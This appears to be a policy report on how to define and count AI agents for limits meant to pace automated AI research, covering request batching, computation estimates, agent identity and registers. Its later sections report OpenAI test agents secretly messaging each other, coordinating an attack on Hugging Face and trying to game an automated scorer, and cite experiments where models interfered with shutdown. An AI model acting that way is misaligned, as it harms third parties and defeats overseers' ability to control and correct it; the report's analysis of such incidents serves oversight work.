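# Choosing the unit of a limit on AI agents: number of agents, simultaneous requests or total computation

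## Why anyone would limit AI agents, and what there is to count

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can pursue a task over many steps. At each step, the model reads the state of the task and chooses an action, the software carries out the action with a tool such as a code editor, web search or command line, and the result goes back to the model. AI companies now run large numbers of agents, some of which work on the next generation of AI models. Anyone who wants to slow that work, or to keep a group of agents small enough for people to supervise, needs a quantity to limit, which could be the number of agents, the number of calls to the model in progress at one moment, or the total computation. These quantities normally tend to rise and fall together, but a limit on one of them gives a company a reason to reduce that one without reducing the others.

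### The request for a brake

"Pacing" now means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support joint work with other countries on technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early copy lists 1,171 signers, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. The software developer Simon Willison later gave the count as 1,324. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke favourably of the idea, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had broken into another company's systems.

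The signers want the means to slow down later, but they leave open what would be limited. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. They say competition makes slowing down difficult, because no company or country wants to do it alone. A joint slowdown therefore needs terms that each party can check the others are following. Anthropic had already said in June that the leading companies would all have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

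The worry behind the letter is that agents do a growing share of AI research. Anthropic says that its model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company merges into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025, though code is only part of research. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician whom Scientific American interviewed, sees this as evidence of a helpful tool, not of "a great leap", and he gives a coordinated slowdown no chance. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, split AI research into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running. They find rapid improvement in engineering and less clear evidence on taste. They also say that a shortage of computing power or diminishing returns to research could keep progress at its present speed. They conclude that governments should now prepare the option of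 pacing, at low cost, in case it proves necessary.

Much of the relevant activity happens out of public view. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, because AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable labour and automating their work helps a leading company get further ahead. A limit on what companies sell to customers would miss this internal use, so a limit aimed at pacing AI development has to apply to the agents a company runs for itself.

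### How an agent runs

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, held in the memory of AI chips (GPUs) in a server. The weights stay the same while the model is in use, and any number of agents can share one copy. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about the length of a short word.

A request is one call to the model, from the input the software sends to the last token that comes back. The server first reads the input, and can process many input tokens at once. It then writes the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. If the output contains an instruction to use a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends a new request. The model does nothing for that agent between the two requests.

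The model also keeps no information between requests, so each new input has to contain everything the agent needs, including the task, its earlier output and the tool results. Servers avoid most of the repeated processing by keeping a KV cache, which stores the intermediate results from text they have already processed. The context window is the maximum length of text the model can handle in one request. When an agent's history approaches that maximum, the software typically replaces it with a summary and continues.

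Real agents follow this pattern, but they vary a great deal. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 357,000 requests made while 43 developers worked with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. One instruction from a developer led on average to 8.8 requests and 10.8 uses of tools. The median request involved about 119,000 tokens of history that the server already held, 875 tokens of new input and 214 tokens of output. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) examines Microsoft's Deep Research, which answers questions by searching a company's documents. The software issued 89 percent of the calls to the model without new human input, and the median input grew from roughly 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the thirtieth call.

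Agents also spend much of their time waiting. In the coding traces, the average request took 11.5 seconds of generation, followed by 16.8 seconds of tool use. The medians were 4.9 seconds and 0.1 seconds, so a few slow tool calls account for most of the delay. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten agent applications and found that in five of them, tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model. They also saw sessions in live services sit idle for minutes or hours between active steps. Such a session is unfinished but uses no computation, so whether it counts as an agent depends on the definition.

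A server rarely works on one request at a time. To write a single token, the chips have to fetch every parameter involved from memory, and fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic on one token. Operators therefore batch: the server fetches the parameters once and uses them to write the next token of many different requests. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the simplest case, a single chip and short inputs:

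time per token = max( p × N / B , 2 × N × b / C )

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes each one occupies, B the bytes the chip can fetch per second, b the number of requests in the batch and C the operations the chip can do per second. The left-hand term is the time for fetching and the right-hand term the time for arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so each step takes as long as the slower of the two. The two times are equal when b = p × C / (2 × B). Nvidia's H100 chip can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so with two-byte parameters the times are equal at around 300 requests. Up to that point an extra request adds almost no time, and a batch of 200 takes no longer per token than a batch of 10. Beyond it, each extra request slows down the whole batch.

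Long histories complicate this picture, because the chip must fetch and hold a separate stored history for each request. Under the memory layout that Arya and colleagues assume, a single very long Deep Research session would need more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100. Large models also need several chips, which adds communication time. Still, an operator can choose to use the same chips to serve a few requests quickly, or many requests more slowly and at a lower cost per request.

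### From requests to computation

An observer could count agents, simultaneous requests (those the servers are processing at a given moment) or output tokens per second. Computation is commonly measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on a chip, or in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour, however efficiently it runs. Two formulas connect most of these quantities.

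The formula for simultaneous requests comes from the study of queues and carries the name of John Little, who published a proof in 1961:

average number in progress = arrival rate × average duration

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) illustrates the law with a supermarket that is empty at opening and closing time. The total time all customers spend in the shop that day, divided by the length of the day, is the average number of people inside. The same total divided by the number of customers is the average length of a visit. So the average number inside equals customers per minute times average minutes per visit, whatever order the shop serves people in and even if there is a rush at noon. On a server, requests take the place of customers. If 20 arrive each second and each takes 40 seconds, 800 are in progress on average. The law gives only the average and doesn't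 limit how many requests can be in progress at once.

Computation can be estimated with the rule of thumb that writing one token takes about 2 FLOP for each active parameter. The factor is 2 because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, as *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) notes. The rule counts only active parameters because many current models send each token through only a part of their parameters. A model with 100 billion active parameters thus needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, regardless of its total number of parameters.

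The rule omits the work of relating each token to the text before it, which grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a fuller version with a term for this work. The extra term is small when the text is much shorter than twelve times the model's width (how many numbers the model uses to represent one token), but agents often work with longer text. For a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, in 80 layers with a width of 10,000, the extra term is about as large as the main one at 119,000 tokens of history, a typical length in the coding traces. The rule of thumb then counts only about half of the computation. Some newer designs relate each token to only part of the earlier text, which reduces the undercount.

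### A reference fleet

To make the limits easier to compare, the rest of this report applies each one to the same invented fleet of 1,000 agents, which run on a model with 100 billion active parameters. Each agent repeats a 50-second cycle. It spends 40 seconds on one request, which produces 2,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second, and then 10 seconds using tools. The agents work around the clock and never wait for a person.

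| Quantity | Value for the fleet | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1,000 | by assumption |
| New requests | 20 a second | 1,000 agents ÷ 50 s |
| Simultaneous requests, on average | 800 | 20 a second × 40 s |
| Output | 40,000 tokens a second | 800 × 50 tokens a second |
| Computation per second | 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 40,000 × 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Computation per day | about 6.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 8 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 s |

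These agents produce more output per request than the real ones in the coding traces, which averaged about 520 tokens. With the average times that Zhu and colleagues report, a thousand busy agents would have about 400 requests in progress, not 800. The assumed speed is close to the medians they report, which were 47 tokens a second for Claude and 34 for Codex, including the wait for the first token.

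The bigger simplification is that the fleet's arithmetic ignores the reading of inputs. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) give some support for this in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, where they found that servers with effective caching reuse most input tokens, which leaves the writing of output as the dominant part of execution. But the coding traces contain 2.34 billion input tokens that the servers had to process afresh, against 187 million output tokens, and a fresh input token needs about as much arithmetic as an output token. Both findings can be true if "execution" means time, since a server reads many tokens at once and writes them one at a time. The omission is still large for a count of FLOP. If each request in the reference fleet also brought in about 6,500 fresh input tokens, the average in those traces, the fleet's computation would be a little over four times the figure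 in the table. That figure is therefore best read as a lower bound, though comparisons of the fleet before and after a limit remain valid if the limit does not change the ratio of reading to writing.

Counting GPU-hours also requires an assumption about how close to full speed the chips run. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so eight of them at full speed could do the fleet's computation in 192 GPU-hours a day. Servers generating text run well below full speed. At 15 percent utilisation, a figure Erdil uses in an example, the fleet would need 53 chips and about 1,280 GPU-hours a day for the same number of FLOP.

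A regulator also has to decide whether to limit a rate, a peak or a total. The 40,000 tokens a second are a rate, so a limit on them must specify the period over which they are averaged. A peak is the highest value at any moment. If the agents ran independently of one another, the number of simultaneous requests would stay mostly between 775 and 825, so a hard ceiling of 800 would interrupt this fleet about half the time. If all the agents started together, there would be 1,000 simultaneous requests for 40 seconds and none for the next 10, and the average would still be 800. A limit on the total over a period, such as 6.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day, lets the company choose when to use the computation. It could run 2,000 agents for twelve hours and switch them off for the other twelve. That might be harmless if the aim is to slow research over months, but it would defeat a limit meant to keep the number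 of agents acting at once within what human supervisors can follow.

This report tests each limit by halving one quantity, letting the company change anything the limit does not mention, and checking whether the fleet's work falls. "Work" means the number of tasks, of the same difficulty and done equally well, that the fleet finishes in a day. The fleet initially completes about 1.73 million requests a day, and that number can stand in for work as long as each request advances its task as far as before. The company reports truthfully and hides nothing from inspectors, but it may read definitions in its own favour, reorganise its agents, buy faster chips or switch to a more efficient model.

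## What counts as one agent, one task or one working history

The reference fleet has 1,000 agents by assumption. A real company would have to count its agents, and the result would depend on what it chose to count. The same fleet contains one set of model weights, a few to a few dozen loaded copies, one company account and 1,000 separate lines of work. A company under a limit on agents has a reason to prefer the definition that gives the lowest count.

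### Candidate definitions

The broadest definition treats each set of model weights as one agent, so the whole reference fleet, which runs on one model, is a single agent. A narrower definition counts each running copy of the weights, loaded into the memory of one group of chips, as an agent. The count then depends on how the operator arranges its servers. Four copies could serve the fleet's 800 simultaneous requests in batches of 200, or eighty copies could serve them in batches of 10, using twenty times as many chips.

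Two other definitions are based on the text rather than the hardware. A conversation is one unbroken transcript, in which each new input to the model repeats everything that came before. A working history is everything an agent has read and written on a task, including the summaries that the software carries forward when the text grows too long. The two are identical until the software first shortens the text, when a new transcript begins but the working history continues.

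A regulator could also look at the software around the model. A process is one running instance of the program that sends the requests and carries out the actions. An account or credential is the identity under which that program accesses a model or other computer systems. A task is a piece of work that a person or another agent has assigned.

### The same cases under each definition

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, show why these definitions give different answers. They imagine a household assistant in 2030 that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult a second company's model and send out a group of small open-source models, and the home network starts using a defence contractor's network. The paper asks whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen, and whether the small models are agents at all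 or only extensions of the others.

The table applies the seven definitions to simpler cases. Each case starts with one agent, except the merger, which starts with two. Each entry gives the number of agents that exist just after the event. "New" means that another agent has replaced the original, so there is still one at any moment but there have been two in total. We assume that subagents and copies use the same model and account as the original.

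| Case | Weights | Server copies | Conversations | Processes | Accounts | Tasks | Working histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent starts ten subagents | 1 | 1 to 11 | 11 | 1 to 11 | 1 | 1 or 11 | 11 |
| A history is copied and continues in two places | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Two histories are merged | 1 | 1 | 1 (new) | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| A summary replaces a long history | 1 | 1 | 1 (new) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
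| A successor takes over from a notes file | 1 | 1 | 1 (new) | 1 (new) | 1 | 1 | 1, perhaps new |
| The model is swapped mid-task | 1 (new) | 1 (new) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent sits idle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The counts differ most when agents start subagents. If an agent starts ten, each has its own input and transcript, but a single program can manage all eleven agents and a single server can process all their requests in one batch. If every agent in the reference fleet did this, the fleet would have 11,000 working histories but still only one set of weights. Ten is a modest number of subagents. Arbel and colleagues cite the developer of Kimi K2.5, which says the model can direct up to 100 on a complex task.

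Copying a history is easy because it is text. A history of median length in the coding traces takes up roughly half a megabyte. The software can save that text and send it to the model twice with different instructions at the end, producing two histories that share a past and then diverge. Arbel and colleagues point out that whoever makes the copy also decides whether to include the weights alone, the weights with their standing instructions, or the entire conversation so far. If they leave out any of the conversation, it is unclear whether the result is a copy or another agent on the same model.

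To merge two histories, the software puts both, or a summary of each, into the input of one agent. If it then closes the originals, one history is left, though that agent may still have two tasks to finish. If it keeps the originals open, there are three histories.

The summary and the notes file are hard to tell apart. In the first case, the model writes a summary, and the software discards the older text and carries on. In the second, an agent writes notes to a file and stops, and a new agent starts by reading the file. Either way, the model receives a new input that opens with a short account of earlier work, and the wording could be identical. If a notes file counts as a summary under the definition, the second case continues the old history; otherwise, it starts a new one. A company could call the text a summary or notes, whichever suited it.

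When the operator swaps the model, the agent keeps its transcript, but the new model has to process the entire history again because it cannot use the intermediate results that the server stored for the old one. An idle agent involves no computation, only saved text. The operator may even shut down the program and restart it when a message arrives, so a count of processes can fall to zero while the history is unchanged.

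For the summary, the successor and the swapped model, every definition gives one agent at any given moment. The definitions disagree only about whether it is the same agent as before, which doesn't matter for a limit on how many agents may exist at once but does matter for some other limits. If each agent could run for at most 24 hours and a successor counted as a new agent, a company could continue a line of work indefinitely by having each agent hand over its notes to a successor once a day. A limit on the number of agents started per month would have the opposite problem, since a company with a few very long tasks could use up its allowance on handovers.

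### Why a task is no firmer

Counting tasks has an advantage over counting agents, because people assign work in recognisable pieces, and a piece of work doesn't change when the model or the server does. But whoever words the instruction decides where one task ends and the next begins. "Fix these twenty faults" is one task, but the same faults sent in twenty separate messages count as twenty tasks, though the resulting work may be the same.

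If each request is a task, the reference fleet completes about 1.73 million tasks a day. If a task is one instruction from a developer, which took an average of 8.8 requests in the coding traces, the fleet completes about 196,000 a day. If the owner has told all 1,000 agents to improve the next model, and that instruction counts as the task, the fleet has only one task and may never finish it.

A regulator could count only the instructions that come from people, which are definite events that a log can record. But where software issues most of the calls to the model, as in Microsoft's Deep Research, most of the activity would happen between those instructions and go uncounted. The count becomes less informative as agents assign more work to one another. Counting the agents' own assignments as well would count the same work twice, because a parent and its ten subagents would have eleven tasks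 between them, and the parent's task is made up of the other ten.

Weighting each task by the time a skilled person would need for it would remove the incentive to split or join tasks, because a five-hour task would count the same as five one-hour tasks. Researchers do estimate such times for test problems, and Arbel and colleagues mention software tasks that take experts nearly five hours. But someone would have to make the same estimate for every task inside a company, including new research whose difficulty becomes clear only afterwards. The reference fleet avoids this problem only because its tasks are assumed to be equally hard. A weighted count also measures output, so a limit on it would limit work itself. A regulator may ultimately want that, but the simpler units were supposed to be a proxy for output.

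### Published counts

Cloudflare, which runs customers' software on its network, allows tens of millions of agents to run at once in a single account. Cloudflare's *Limits* explains how this is possible. Each agent corresponds to one "Durable Object", a small program with its own identity and up to 1 gigabyte of stored data. The agent may use 30 seconds of processor time, which resets with each incoming request, message or scheduled job. It may also wait for any length of time, for example (as the documentation notes) for a language model's answer. The language model's work therefore does not count toward the agent's allowance, and an agent can count as running while no model is working for it.

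At the reference fleet's 53 chips per 1,000 agents, ten million agents working at the same pace would need about 530,000 chips, so one customer account can have that many Cloudflare agents only if nearly all of them are waiting. A gigabyte can store the text of about 2,000 histories of the median length in the coding traces, so a single Cloudflare agent could hold what would be 2,000 agents under another way of counting. According to the same documentation, Cloudflare also limits each account to about 250,000 "definitions", the types of agent that a customer has written, but one definition can have any number of running agents.

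Anthropic's figure is closer to what a limit on AI research would need. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents had been doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* specifies that this was the company's most-used internal platform, so other agents may have been running elsewhere. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as "over 30,000" and mentions a framework for tracking agents and the amount of work they do. None of the three articles defines an agent or indicates whether subagents are included.

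That omission could change the figure by a large factor. Suppose each agent with an assignment from a person had ten subagents. If Anthropic counted both parents and subagents, the 30,000 agents would represent about 2,700 assignments. If it counted only the parents, there would be 330,000 working histories.

Soni also reports, from the same disclosure, that Anthropic screened more than a billion agent decisions in August, which gives a rough idea of how busy the agents were. If those decisions came from the same 30,000 agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. In the coding traces, a request and the tool use that followed it took about 28 seconds on average. At that pace, some 10,600 agents working without pause could have made a billion decisions in a month, so the 30,000 agents may have been waiting around two-thirds of the time. Alternatively, Anthropic's agents may take longer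 over each step, or only some steps may count as decisions. The figure could mean 30,000 busy agents or a third as many, which matters to anyone using it to set a limit.

Anthropic uses other units for monitoring and research. Mint reports that an after-the-fact monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those go to people. In a study of its coding tool, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people over seven months. These units suit their purposes, since monitoring involves reading text and a study of users has to identify the users. But comparing 30,000 agents running at one time with 400,000 sessions over seven months requires knowing how long a session lasts and how many agents it contains.

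### What philosophers count

Philosophers have considered many of the same candidates when asking what a person is talking to in a conversation with a language model, and whether it could have a mind. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that it is best understood as a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than as the abstract model or a piece of hardware.

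*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) goes through Chalmers's reasoning about what we talk to when we talk to an AI. He rules out the model partly because it is a fixed mathematical function that doesn't change during a conversation, whereas the thing we talk to does. He also rules out the hardware, because servers batch the work of many conversations, so no single piece of hardware corresponds to one conversation. *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (Shiller, 2025) also describes this batching. A regulator therefore can't identify agents by inspecting chips, but can still count the chips.

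That leaves what Chalmers calls a virtual instance, roughly one model's part in one conversation, wherever the computation happens. But some services switch a conversation between a standard model and a slower one that reasons at length. Each switch would bring in a different virtual instance, so a person could talk to several in one sitting without noticing. Chalmers's answer is the thread, a sequence of virtual instances that each take over the conversation's context from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on several machines around the world although the customer sees one cart.

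A thread in this sense is close to a working history, and it gives the same result when the model is swapped. The reasons for preferring it are also reasons for a regulator to follow the text rather than the machines. Philosophers don't agree on much beyond this. Beckmann and Butlin report that Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates. They consider counting by persona, a stable pattern of behaviour that corresponds to a region of the model's internal activity. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes the two versions they compare. One treats each stretch of a conversation in which a persona is present as a separate candidate for a mind, while the other treats all such stretches on the same model as a single candidate. If the reference fleet's agents all have the same persona, the first version gives at least 1,000 candidates and the second gives one. Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence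 as preliminary and don't claim to have settled the matter.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of LLMs and leaves out phenomenology, the study of what experience is like. That may be a fair objection to a theory of minds, but it hardly matters for counting agents, tasks or working histories, because logs can record only the mechanics.

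Arbel and colleagues would count AI agents by their goals. They want the law to be able to penalise AI agents directly, and a penalty deters only if it reaches the thing whose goals led to the harm. They illustrate this with identical twins, one of whom always gets the blame. If the twins are indifferent to each other, the law has to treat them as two agents, or the one who escapes blame has no reason to behave. If each is equally happy when either gets what she wants, the law has to punish both to deter either.

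There is a little evidence that models differ on this point. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which some models interfered with attempts to shut them down, and did so more often when they were told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues read this as a sign that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies, but a change in behaviour after a change in wording is weak support for a claim about goals. Counting goals would require far better instruments. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose using a model's internal activity to measure how persistently it pursues its goals, but they have yet to validate the method, and it would not establish whether two agents have the same goal. Counting by goals would also be awkward for a limit on the number of agents, because the 1,000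 agents of the reference fleet, all working on the same research programme, might count as one.

### Whether a workable convention is enough

A regulator could reply that these questions don't need true answers. Nobody has settled what a company really is, but tax authorities can still count companies because the law says that a company exists when someone registers it. Arbel and colleagues take this approach. After listing the reasons why AI agents are hard to identify, they propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation", which AIs would run and identifiable people would own. It could own property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its official acts would need a digital certificate. Just as an ordinary corporation remains the same legal person even if every owner and employee changes, an algorithmic corporation would remain the same through any number of copies, mergers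 and new models.

The paper also predicts that such corporations would become coherent agents over time. The AIs in charge would need money and computing power for their goals, so they would share control only with AIs they trusted to have the same goals, and badly organised corporations would run out of resources. This is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet. Even if it proves correct, the proposal would help a court identify whom to sue, but it wouldn't help a regulator count the agents at work, since the entire reference fleet could belong to one corporation.

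The comparison with tax law fails at the same point. Tax law defines a company mainly to establish who owes the tax. The amount depends on profit, so if a company splits in two, the halves together usually owe about what the whole did. Counting companies becomes a problem only when the amount depends on how many there are, for example when each pays a lower rate on its first slice of profit. Owners then gain by splitting their business, and tax codes typically respond by treating companies under common control as one. A limit on agents creates the opposite incentive, because a company gains by having fewer of them. A rule that combined everything under common control would count all of a company's agents as one. The regulator would instead need a rule for separating agents, which would have to specify the smallest thing that counts as one.

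So a convention is enough, provided that the count it produces changes when the activity does. Accounts and legal entities are easy to count in all seven cases, but their number is the same whether a company runs ten agents or ten thousand. They are useful for tracing an action to a responsible person, which is also the main purpose of schemes to give agents identifiers. The number of sets of weights also stays the same as a company adds agents. The number of processes grows with the number of agents only if the programmer gives each agent its own process.

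The working history is a better unit if it comes with two rules. First, a history counts separately if the software can continue it while the history it came from is still open. This covers both subagents and copies. A successor doesn't raise the count, because its predecessor has stopped, and the regulator never has to decide whether a file contains a summary or notes. Second, a history might count only if it has had a request or a tool running within, say, the past hour. Any saved transcript can be resumed, so without a cut-off every conversation a company has stored would count as an agent.

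The length of that period is arbitrary, but it greatly affects the count. In the reference fleet, no agent goes more than 10 seconds without a request, so any period longer than that gives a count of 1,000. With no waiting period and tool use excluded, the count would average 800, which is the number of simultaneous requests. The choice would matter more for real services, because their sessions can sit idle for minutes or hours. A short period would exclude those sessions, while a long one would include many agents that do almost nothing.

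With both rules in place, the reference fleet has 1,000 agents, or 11,000 if each starts ten subagents. The rules still handle mergers poorly, because two histories that merge count as one even if both tasks continue. A model that follows several lines of reasoning inside one request also has only one history. Each history counts equally regardless of output, so an agent that writes 2,000 tokens every 50 seconds counts the same as one that writes a short reply every 50 minutes, although the first produces at least sixty times as much text.

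## The case for counting agents, and how the count can be met without doing less

There is no known published proposal to cap the number of AI agents, though one may exist. The nearest ideas limit something else. Boddy and Joseph would limit how agentic any one system may be, judged by how rigid its preferences are, how far it operates without people and how persistently it pursues its goals. A company could still run any number of agents below that limit. An opinion piece in Common Dreams calls for enforceable limits on what agents are authorized to do, whatever their number. The case for limiting the number of agents therefore has to draw on arguments made for other purposes.

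### What speaks for a headcount

A count of agents is easy to understand. When Anthropic disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing its research and engineering, newspapers could print the figure without explaining what a FLOP is, and a legislator who wanted to halve that number could say so in one sentence.

Counting agents also fits the way researchers already describe the risk. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, treat AI systems as a research workforce that builds better AI, which then enlarges the workforce. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, one leading company's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at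 Frontier AI Companies*, cite a similar measure from OpenAI, whose research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of a human researcher. If agents are workers, limiting how many a company may have seems the obvious way to slow AI development.

The comparison gives only limited support to a cap on the number of agents. The "millions" are an estimate of how many agents a given amount of computing power could support, so the underlying quantity is computation. Chan and colleagues also argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. A cap on the number of agents doesn't limit how fast each one works.

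The argument from supervision is stronger, because human attention doesn't grow when a company buys more chips. Osmani's *Your parallel Agent limit* quotes Simon Willison as saying that running four coding agents in parallel wore him out by eleven in the morning. If a rule allowed four agents per supervisor, the reference fleet would need 250 supervisors on duty at all times, or about 1,050 people working 40-hour weeks, since its agents never stop. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would need about 31,500 people. Such a rule would severely limit how many agents a company could run.

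The figure of four comes from one developer's experience, and a company would argue that agents with routine tasks need far less attention. Current practice is at the other extreme. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring flags only one or two transcripts in every thousand, and people read about 50 each week, from a total of 50 to 100 million. Any ratio of agents to people that let a person follow what the agents do would change how these companies work, and this may be the best reason to count agents.

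### Harms that come from numbers

Some harms may also depend on how many agents act together. The best evidence comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to measure their hacking skills, intending each to work alone. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened.

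METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly meant to find out how the scorer worked.

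Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk but gave the others information. They also divided up the work, and one agent issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs, the run's agent had at some point received work that could be traced to that coordinator.

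It is less clear whether a limit on the number of agents would have prevented any of this. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 were at most 6 percent of them, so a group of that size could still have formed among 10,000. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message. METR did not rerun the test with smaller groups, so nobody knows how many agents the attack needed. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents to read much of the transcript material, and they describe those agents as often unreliable, although the broad scale of the incident doesn't depend on any single transcript.

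Groups of agents may become more capable as companies train them to cooperate. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to send messages and encouraging them to pursue goals together. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said he worries that such a swarm could be able to take over "the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. If this worry is even roughly right, though it isn't a forecast with a method behind it, companies shouldn't be allowed to run more than a certain number of cooperating agents, and a limit on computation wouldn't specify that number.

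### Identifiers, registers and the Sybil problem

Counting agents requires a register of them, and people have proposed several ways to identify each agent. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and others suggest giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that anyone dealing with it can look up what it is and who is responsible for it. Their later paper *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds ways to link an agent's identity to a person or company. Arbel and colleagues compare this task to the "know your customer" rules in banking, which tie each transaction to an identifiable person.

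A draft bill from US senator Mark Warner would require some agents that act on a person's behalf, and their providers, to register with the Federal Trade Commission before representing a user and to keep real-time records of their actions (DLA Piper, 2026). CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the register as a list of companies that sell agent software. One entry could therefore cover a product with any number of running copies, including none.

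Even keeping an internal list seems to be difficult. IBM's *What is AI Agent Sprawl?* cites a finding from IBM's research institute that only 18 percent of organisations have a current and complete inventory of their agents, though IBM sells products for this problem and so has an interest in the result. The same page repeats a Gartner forecast that the average Fortune 500 company will use over 150,000 agents by 2028, five times as many as Anthropic reported for its main research platform. Presumably each of Gartner's agents does much less work, or Gartner is counting something else.

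The best-known difficulty with registers of this kind is the Sybil problem, which the computer scientist John Douceur described in 2002. If identities are easy to create, one participant in a network can create a thousand and appear to be a thousand participants. Douceur showed that, under realistic conditions, a network can't reliably prevent this without a central authority to vouch for identities. The problem arises wherever each identity brings a benefit, such as a vote or a free trial. The usual defences make identities harder to get, for example by charging for them or checking passports.

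Under a headcount limit, each identity uses up part of an allowance, so the company instead wants as few identities as possible, with as much work as possible behind each. The usual defences strengthen this incentive, because the harder an identity is to get, the more a company gains by sharing it. A digital certificate can prove that an action came from registered agent number 212, but not that only one line of work is using that number. The algorithmic corporation that Arbel and colleagues propose allows such sharing by design. Its human owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to any number of subordinate AIs under one registration.

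### Halving the fleet without halving its work

Suppose the regulator cuts the reference fleet from 1,000 registered agents to 500, and defines an agent as one registered identity. If the company switches off half the fleet, the work falls by half. But the company can keep the amount of work the same by letting each remaining agent run two threads, meaning two separate working histories that share one registration. Each thread keeps to the old 50-second cycle.

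| Quantity | Before the limit | 500 agents, one thread each | 500 agents, two threads each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Working histories | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| New requests per second | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Simultaneous requests, on average | 800 | 400 | 800 |
| Output tokens per second | 40,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Computation per day (FLOP) | 6.9 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²⁰ |
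| Requests completed per day | 1.73 million | 0.86 million | 1.73 million |

Putting two threads under each agent changes the number of registrations but not the chips, the model or the text it writes. The company had to change only the part of its software that assigns identifiers, and it has told the regulator nothing false.

The comparison with a workforce also fails here. A limit on human employees restricts work because someone who takes on a second project has less time for the first, whereas an agent can run a second thread without slowing the first if there are chips for both. The supervision rule fails too, since a person in charge of four registered agents would have eight lines of work to follow if each agent ran two threads.

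The obvious remedy is to count working histories instead of registrations. The fleet in the last column would then have 1,000 agents, twice its allowance. This is an improvement because a history that handles one request at a time can't produce text faster than the model writes it. At 50 tokens a second, 500 histories can produce at most 25,000 tokens a second, compared with 40,000 before. The company would then have to look for lines of work that the definition leaves out, or ways to get more from each history.

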